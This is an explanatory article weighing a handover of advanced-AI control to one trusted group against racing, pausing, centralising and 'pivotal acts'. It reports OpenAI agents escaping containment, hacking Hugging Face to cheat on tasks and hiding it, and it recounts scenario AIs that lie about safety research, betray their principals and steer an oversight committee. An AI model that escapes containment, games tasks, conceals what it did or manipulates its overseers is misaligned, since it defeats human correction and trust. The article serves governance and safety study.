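# Transferring control of advanced AI to a trusted group, or racing to build it

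## What is being handed over, to whom, and what the alternatives are

A handover would move control over the most capable AI systems from the companies and states now competing to build them to one trusted group. That group could be a company, a government, a coalition, or a body that states create by treaty. Trust in the group is part of the proposal, and much of the dispute is about whether any such group would deserve it. Supporters mostly fear that developers in a hurry will build something they cannot control, while opponents mostly fear what the group would do once nobody could stop it.

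### Why a few people might control the only very capable systems

The argument concerns superintelligence, the usual name for AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, and today's models are uneven by that standard. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, a weekly survey of AI news, still judged AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

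Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It becomes harder to check as systems become more capable than the people checking them. But a client can direct a lawyer who knows far more law, provided the lawyer is honest, and alignment research tries to make the same possible with a machine. Martin (2026) is therefore too quick to argue, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that once models are more capable than their designers, the designers have by definition lost the ability to impose their will.

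Speed turns a technical worry into a question about who governs. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist quoted in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI research is itself intellectual work, so AI that does it well produces better AI, which does it faster. The companies call the complete version of this recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that others use the phrase for any contribution by AI to the next model. Recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense has not begun, but the looser kind has gone on for years, since programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for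 the next.

A developer's lead is its distance from the next developer, usually measured in months. In an ordinary market, a three-month lead means a somewhat better product. But if AI has sped up research at the leading company tenfold, three months there produce two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and a follower three months behind faces a far more capable system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, so outsiders might not notice the lead. *AI 2040*, a scenario with policy recommendations from the forecasters at AI Futures, concludes that a tiny group, possibly one person, would effectively control the world's only superintelligences "for some months".

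This forecast depends more on compounding than on the size of the lead, which AI Futures does not expect to be large. If AI doubles the pace of research and the effect stops there, a three-month lead amounts to six months of progress at the old pace. That would be a good commercial advantage but a poor basis for gaining power over others. At any pace of research, a rival that steals the leading model also eliminates the lead immediately.

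### Two dangers

Loss of control means that misaligned AI systems act on their own aims and humans can no longer correct them. Apollo Research notes that the phrase appears in legislation, including California's Senate Bill 53. In a small case in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Martin, they did it to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed it. The fear is that nobody will be able to reverse an escape like this.

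Power concentration means that a very small number of people gain control that others cannot check or reverse. It can happen without any malfunction, because AI that faithfully obeys a handful of people is the tool they would need to gain such control. Solving alignment therefore removes the danger of misaligned AI but not the danger of power concentration. In the extreme case, a group seizes permanent control of a state. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also describes a milder case, in which everybody outside the project loses access to the most capable AI and, with it, much of their ability to shape their own lives.

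It is hard to reduce both haste and the concentration of power, because the obvious way to reduce haste is to have fewer competitors, which leaves fewer people able to say no. The strength of this tradeoff is uncertain. A merged Western project might provoke China to go faster, in which case power would be more concentrated and development at least as rushed.

### Handing over to people and handing off to machines

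A handover transfers control of AI to a group of humans, while an AI handoff transfers research, decisions or authority from humans to AI systems. Public debate in late 2026 confuses the two because the fashionable word "handoverism" refers to the second. Mowshowitz uses it for planning to let AIs take charge. Axios, citing its sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI, and said that executives elsewhere were pushing back against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that turning governance over to AI is "a terrible idea" and that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. His position is compatible with either supporting or opposing placing the technology with a single human group.

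Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, further divides the handoff into trust and decisions. Humans hand off trust when they put AI systems in a position to ruin them and rely on the systems not to do so. They hand off decisions when AI makes the choices in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. Kokotajlo's analogy is a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

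The distinction matters for handovers. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario on which Kokotajlo draws, a human Oversight Committee commands an army of superintelligences. When the AI negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, the committee doesn't object, because it has learned that the AI patiently talks it out of every objection. The committee is formally a trusted group in full command, but the AI in effect makes the decisions. One reader of Kokotajlo's draft suggested a subtler case, in which a president personally makes every decision but bases it on briefings that an AI wrote.

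Another reader objected that the idea of a handoff is poorly defined. A company's employees could wreck it if they all conspired, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed off trust. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight and how many checks remain, and Kokotajlo admitted that he was somewhat dissatisfied with the terms too. The objection has force because a handoff comes in degrees, and there may never be a day when anyone knowingly decides to make one.

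### What changes hands, and who could receive it

"Control of AI" is shorthand for at least four things, which do not have to travel together.

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Because weights can be copied perfectly, a company that gives them to a trusted group still has them unless someone makes it delete its copy. For the same reason, a thief can take a copy while the original stays in place.

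Computing power cannot be copied, and it limits how many instances of a model can run and how many experiments researchers can try. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A group that received the weights without the chips would have a brilliant assistant but could not run a workforce of that size.

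Research staff know how to train the next model and can resign, which gives them a kind of veto over any transfer they dislike. That veto may be weakening as AI agents take on more of the work. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports on a company study which found that AI agents at Anthropic work six hours for every hour worked by employees, but that employees are still critical to the work.

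The last thing that could be handed over is the right to decide whether a finished model stays inside the company, goes to selected customers or goes on general sale. A government could take over this right through licensing, without moving any chips. For now, companies largely exercise it themselves. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it was using internally and had not released by early November.

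Handing control to the leading company would require moving the least, because it already has its own weights, chips and staff. Its rivals would have to stop, merge into it or lose the means to compete. A national government has legal authority and the best security services, but limited attention. Forethought points out that there is only one American president, and expects a single project to grow closer to the government than several would. A coalition of states would pool the developers of allied countries. A treaty body would be an organisation that rivals such as the United States and China set up together, with its own staff and computers. It would have the widest claim to speak for those affected, but would need the longest negotiation before it could act.

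### The four options

The first option is to stay in the race. Companies and states keep competing under whatever regulation governments manage to pass, and each moves faster than it otherwise would for fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. Anthropic adds a "race to the top", which Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like pressures spread them.

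The second is a short pause followed by a fast handover. The leading developer stops improving its most capable systems, while safety work and existing uses continue, and control then passes to a trusted group before rivals catch up. The pause can last only as long as the developer's lead. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a leading company two to nine months in a related plan, which ends in an AI handoff.

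The third is a single project under public control. One government, or several together, would merge the frontier developers into one organisation that answers to public authorities. Private companies might still sell services built on its models.

The fourth option is to slow every developer while keeping power spread among many. States would agree to shared limits and verify compliance, so that nobody gets ahead by slowing down less than the others. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make such a deal, superintelligence is delayed until 2040, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders in the meantime.

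### The frontier in late 2026

The urgency of the choice depends on how much AI research AI already does, and the best figures come from one company. Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, doing large chunks under close direction, but it did not run without people in any measured area.

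An outside check followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its central estimate, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's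 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

If the doubling is real, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half the growth. If the total doubles while compute grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast. Improving methods takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, tripling the output takes nine times the labour (three squared). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve,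 though METR finds such self-reports hard to interpret. Squaring also magnifies any error in the estimated acceleration. If it is 1.4 instead of two, the same calculation gives a little over three.

None of this is yet recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, while Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Summaries tend to make such tentative claims sound more certain. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) read a July letter from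 over 1,300 employees of frontier companies as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, but in the text that Clark reproduces, the companies believe they "could be close".

Four American companies lead the field: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose heads all backed a slowdown in September. It is much harder to establish how far apart they are. Released products are a poor guide because both Anthropic and OpenAI hold stronger models internally, though Axios, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, assumes that Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December published their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve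 problems and write code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz) notes that scores also vary with the training data and with how each company splits text into pieces. For these reasons, even two published curves don't show how many months one company is ahead of the other.

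## The case for staying in the race

Outsiders cannot measure the leading company's lead, but supporters of racing agree that it is worth protecting. They give three reasons, often in the same speech: the better side must build the most powerful AI before the worse side does, several rivals check one another better than a single guardian would check itself, and rivals will keep building whatever a cautious developer does. The first two reasons conflict, because a democracy that must finish first needs a long lead, and rivals can check one another only if none of them is far ahead.

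### The better side must arrive first

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued for staying in the race through a strategy he called an "entente". Tegmark (2024) quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* in order to attack it. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting AI to gain "robust military superiority" (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits to every country that backs the coalition (the carrot). As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they did better by giving up the contest than by fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage might be enough to start this process. He hoped it would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies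 had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military argument in *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays from June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows about a year later, and with it a decisive military advantage. He fears that if China built superintelligence first, totalitarian rule over the whole world could become stable. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said the stakes are "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

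Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to lead for the sake of safety. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he writes that the country could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion. Washington would then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

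Some people in AI companies apply the same reasoning to their own employer. Tegmark, who opposes them, says they believe that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei does call humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". The company version of the argument requires that the careful company be more careful than whoever would take its place, and that its presence at the frontier not make the others go faster. It needs no claim about military power.

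A frontier company also has the most capable systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing in *Against racing to AGI*, but they count this among the better arguments for it. Researchers often cannot tell whether a finding about a weak model will hold for a strong one, and strong models may do some of the alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too.

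The national version of the argument assumes that one can tell which side is better. An essay in the magazine Current Affairs mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while he helps to arm an American government that had just invaded another country. Amodei's argument compares the two sides, so American wrongs refute it only if Chinese dominance would be no worse. But whoever held office when the entente gained military superiority would control it, and Amodei could not know in 2024 who that would be.

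### What the winner would face

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, replies that neither side could control the AGI it built, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He challenges the companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and does not accept secrecy as an excuse. Even a company that lost the race would want the winner's system to be under control, he argues, so it has good reason to share its plan.

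Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that humans could lose control, but disagree with him about how likely it is. Tegmark's reply is therefore very strong if alignment will take decades, and much weaker if a few well-used months would be enough. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States having a large enough lead to take those months. Tegmark expects an American sprint to make a Chinese one almost certain, with both sides cutting corners, and in that case there may be no lead to use.

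Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for whether a model is dangerous. The results are of little use to a developer who won't stop for fear of falling behind. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrives.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) raise a different objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the assumptions that would justify a race, namely that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that, under these same assumptions, a government would have to avoid war, then loss of control, and then the collapse of its own system of checks and balances.

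The danger of war arises before anyone finishes building superintelligence. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can strike back after an attack. If an American superintelligence could destroy that ability, leaders in Beijing and Moscow would see the project as a threat to their countries' survival and would have reason to stop it early. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, betting that Washington would not answer a limited strike with a nuclear one. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Spying is an easier way to keep up, so a leader with weak security would lose its lead to theft, but perfect security would leave rivals with no option but force.

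Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a project to build superintelligence could avoid being attacked by rivals. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing to build it. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and staff movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might not attack because they expect to win the race, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time for safety.

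If the project survives, its owners must control the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely the owners are to fail. They argue only that failure is both worse and more likely if the racers are right that the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces. Such a system could also defeat its owner's forces. It could gain that advantage only by a sudden leap, since gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene, and a sudden leap leaves little time to check whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still work. But a sudden leap also weakens the case for expecting war, because rivals might not see it coming in time to attack.

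The company executives, project leaders or security officials who controlled an obedient superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the United States as over China. That would make a successful coup far more likely, so even if the US raced in the name of liberal democracy and won, it could lose liberal democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman think a race increases this risk, because a secret and hurried project leaves the public no say in how the system is built or whom it obeys.

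Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing applies only to a race for decisive military superiority. A government that merely wants better AI than its rivals, for its economy and its army, can reject the assumption that leads to the three dangers. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that such a policy need not include a race to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues also count war and loss of control as dangers, but they first list a simpler one, that the United States might lose the race. They are also less sure that a rival would attack. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless computing. Still, the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and visible signs of an intelligence explosion might persuade a rival to do the same. War could also start by miscalculation.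 Inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might each expect to win.

Rendall and colleagues find further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that China would not attack before the American system was ready, and that the United States could then either intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that the American government wants such a regime, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

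### Whether a lead would bring domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant. Advocates of racing seem to imagine that AI one level more capable than a rival's is enough to dominate that rival. Dominance might instead require level 30 against the rival's level 15. Military strength also depends on the number of weapons, and AI that designs a better drone still needs factories to build it.

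Big leads are also hard to keep. A rival can steal a model's weights, or train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to ordinary customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' cybersecurity in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the most determined efforts of a powerful state. Abiri (2025) reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

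Such figures are for a period before AI did much of the research, and an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into one of years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a faster explosion makes it less likely that any human will control the resulting AI, and that domination requires such control. That is a good reason not to want an explosion, but it does not show that rivals would keep up. Whether a short lead can turn into domination remains open, but the case for racing has a serious problem either way. If it can, the dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* apply in full. If not, there is much less reason to fear coming second than Aschenbrenner believes.

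### Rivals as a check on one another

The idea that several power holders are safer than one is much older than AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group that Katzke and Futerman quote, recalls that the country's founders were "wary of overly concentrated power in a single institution or individual". On this view, a company or state that abused its AI systems would face others with systems almost as good. Customers and staff could leave for a competitor, and a government that distrusted one company's account of its models could ask another to check it. A single guardian would face only the checks it had agreed to, and might be able to remove them.

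States could check one another more harshly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to do this in 2025 called "mutual assured AI malfunction", which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine in detail. Each great power would let the others know that it will sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, first covertly, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. Since every project is vulnerable, no power would try to build superintelligence.

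The scheme could fail in several ways. Better security might protect AI projects from sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only option. One government might wrongly conclude that another was training a forbidden model and bomb its data centre. The threat also works only if every power believes it. And as algorithms and chips improve, developers will need smaller and less conspicuous data centres, so the deterrent will gradually stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless think the idea deserves study, because it might gain time. They don't count it as racing, since its purpose is to slow everyone down.

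Supporters of racing can want a balance of power, or a long lead that gives the leader time for safety work, but they cannot have both at once. Rivals can check the leader's power only while they are close behind, so a leader that is months ahead has nobody to check it during that time.

Rivals are also better at restraining one another's ambitions than at preventing one another's mistakes. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step, they disagree about how dangerous it is, and the least cautious one decides for all of them. A second company can offer customers an alternative to a tyrannical competitor, but it cannot recall a misaligned system that the competitor has released. The argument from rivalry is therefore a serious answer to concerns about power concentration but a poor one to concerns about loss of control.

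### Rivals will not stop

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and several of his competitors agreed, but President Donald Trump refused. Asked the next day whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which was his third such rejection in three days by Scribner's count (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). He also called the companies' warnings "a hoax" (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

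Responses elsewhere were also largely negative. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the slowdown as an American containment strategy, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Companies also lack a good record of restraint. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI companies with the scientists who agreed on precautions for DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

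David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is compatible with Trump's position, because if one American company stopped, its domestic competitors would keep the country ahead. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. Amodei's proposal still contained part of the entente. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

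Trump's statements are good evidence that the United States would not stop in September 2026, but they are not evidence about China. An official in Beijing could still quote them to argue that China must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way, and *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly complains that *Situational Awareness* helps to create a world of hostile national projects by describing one.

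Rendall and colleagues looked at China's public statements and conduct and found no clear sign that it was racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as concluding that people associated with the United States had built and promoted the story of a Chinese race almost entirely by themselves. They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. However, public evidence could miss a secret programme. More importantly, the argument that rivals won't stop requires only that China would build superintelligence if others stopped, whether or not it is racing today.

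A state's best choice then depends on how it ranks the outcomes. The table shows the value of each combination of choices to one state. The figures are illustrative and cannot be compared across columns.

| What the two states do | Racers' view | Revised view | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
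| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a better outcome whatever its rival does, so both states race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Their revision lowers the value of racing alone, which may not bring domination, and of a mutual race, which may bring catastrophe. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. Even on the revised figures, however, racing never does worse than restraint. The two give equal payoffs if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore has to rest on something other than these payoffs, and they offer two further considerations, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

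Katzke and Futerman rank the outcomes differently. They value racing alone far below mutual restraint, because even a state that races alone faces war, loss of control and dictatorship. This makes the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as it believes the other will. On their figures, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than one in nine. They infer that verification of an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

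That low threshold depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a mutual race, but Aschenbrenner regards defeat as a catastrophe. If holding back alone has a payoff of minus 10 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 58 per cent confident in its rival before restraint is the better choice. The trust dilemma survives, but much more of that confidence has to come from verification. Whether rivals will stop thus depends partly on how much each fears coming second, and Trump's slogan suggests that he fears it a good deal.

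### Centralising in order to race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project put the American effort to build an atomic bomb under government control. A similar programme for AGI would end much of the domestic competition so that the United States could beat China. Katzke and Futerman attribute a similar position to Aschenbrenner.

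Racing and centralisation are therefore compatible. Trump's resistance to new rules leaves American companies racing one another as well as China, whereas the commission would keep only the race with China. People who support racing because the better side must build advanced AI first can accept either arrangement, but those who support it because rivals check one another should object to the commission's plan, since it could leave only one American holder of the most capable AI.

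Centralising may not protect the lead either. Key information leaked from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. Strict secrecy could put off talented researchers. Katzke and Futerman also warn that concentrating the work would make it easier for an adversary to stop all of it with one attack.

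## The case for a short pause followed by a fast handover

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead and then use part of it for safety work. Other writers have developed that idea into a separate plan for people who fear loss of control but doubt that rivals will ever agree to stop. Its main attraction is that only one developer or government has to choose it.

Under this plan, a careful developer gets ahead of all the others and stops making its systems more capable once they can do most AI research. It spends the following weeks or months on alignment, with AI doing much of the work. Then, before the next developer reaches the same level, it moves quickly either to build superintelligence first or to stop its rivals from building it. By then, control of advanced AI has passed to a single group, whether or not anyone outside the group agreed.

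The last step has to be quick because the pause uses up the developer's lead. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that whoever holds the first superintelligences will have a pressing reason to use them against competitors, who would otherwise catch up. The plan therefore requires a developer to be very patient and then very aggressive within the same year.

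### How much time political will can buy

Greenblatt ranks plans by the political will they need. Each step down the ladder leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who secures the time | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
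| D | A small team inside a company that does not slow down | No delay, and limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk that misaligned AI takes over at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are his own judgments, and nobody has data that could confirm them. He still concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Someone who would much prefer Plan A can reasonably work on Plan C if no treaty is in sight.

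*AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, uses the same letters for the choices an American president might face in about 2029. Under its Plan C, which Kokotajlo also calls "burn the lead", the United States regulates its companies only as much as it can without losing to China, so the delay is a few months at most. Plan B adds measures to hold China back. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that these could range from strict export controls to cyber sabotage or military strikes.

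Some such measures seem hard to avoid if Washington wants as much time as Greenblatt's Plan B provides. Kokotajlo estimates the American lead over China at about six months. A government that wanted two years for safety work would have to delay China by another year and a half, and using force to do so would create the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe. In AI Futures' short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, Washington tries to negotiate first, but the talks fail because it refuses to let China verify American compliance. The conflict in these scenarios therefore follows from a decision that an American president could have made differently.

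### When to stop, and what to do with the time

The most detailed version of Plan C is a roadmap that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted as a supplement to *AI 2040*. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead. Its managers would slow down for several months to reduce the danger but accept a large chance of losing control to win.

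The company prepares until AI triples the labour that goes into its research. If Cotra's estimate of a four- to ninefold increase is right, Anthropic is already past that point. After the tripling, a company has to worry seriously about scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be aligned while it pursues other aims, but AI systems are also very useful for safety work. The pause begins only when they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, provided the company can make them trustworthy.

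The case for stopping so late is that more capable AI can do more safety work in a month. A three-month pause gives safety researchers nine months' worth of work at the old pace if AI makes them three times as productive, and thirty months' worth if it makes them ten times as productive. The researchers can also study systems closer to the ones they fear. In return, Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control before the pause. They would stop earlier if the company could no longer contain its systems, or if its lead were unusually long.

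That calculation includes only labour. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck at about this level, since people have to check the AI's work before relying on it. Thirty months' worth of output might then lead to much less than thirty months of progress.

The company also can't use its whole lead on the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen would use most of the lead and keep the rest so that there is time to build the next generation of systems with some care. They write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap. They recommend the roadmap to a developer with few resources for safety and no better option.

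### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed story of a pause and handover is one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, is doing most of the company's research, and safety staff have found signs that it is working against them. With a Chinese developer about two months behind, an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the first ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity.

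In the second ending, the committee starts with a modest precaution, cutting off the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Investigators can now read the messages and question copies separately, and they discover that Agent-4 has lied about its safety research. OpenBrain shuts it down and goes back to an older, weaker model.

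The handover happens at about the same time. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to transfer most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent. This removes its domestic rivals and helps it make up for lost time against China. But Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that ten times the computing power makes AI research only about three times as fast, so two and a half times the computing power makes it only about one and a half times as fast.

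OpenBrain then builds a new series of models that reason in readable English. The first is less capable than Agent-4, but researchers can see what it is doing, and they use it to build aligned successors. By mid-2028 the company has a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China has one too, but it is misaligned. The two AIs negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government in return for resources in space. A bloodless coup later topples the Communist Party. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

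Americans still vote in 2028, and the ending is mostly happy. But the committee holds power that no court or legislature could take from it by force, and some members have daydreamed about using that power to take over the world. They don't, but nothing in the story makes their restraint likely. Humanity also has to be lucky several times before that: the safety staff notice the deception in time, a pause of months is enough to solve alignment, and the Chinese AI is willing to bargain.

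Kokotajlo does not recommend this course. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that the ending is a "terrifying path" and that nobody should aim for it. *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence that a late pause would work, since even its lead author doubts it. It is more useful as a list of what would have to go right.

### Pivotal acts

The idea that one team should use its AI to stop everyone else is older than these scenarios. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called such a step a "pivotal act". Suppose one team builds an AI that is aligned well enough to carry out a single large task. Other teams will soon build similarly powerful systems, some of them unsafe. The first team therefore has to use its AI to stop the others, after which humanity can take as long as it needs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's stock example was to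 destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on, though he did not offer it as the actual plan.

A short lead is enough for a pivotal act, if the team can use it. A pivotal act also requires less alignment than a good future would, because the AI only has to do one job safely and doesn't have to share human values in general.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected to the idea in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) because he thought the plan would do harm long before anyone could carry it out. A company that intends to shut down other people's projects by force gives them good reason to treat it as a threat. They will share less of their safety research with it, and they may go faster to avoid being at its mercy. Inside the company, staff who dislike the plan will leave or stop trusting their leaders. Critch preferred that a developer show governments how dangerous the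 technology is and let governments control it, so that many parties bring about the change.

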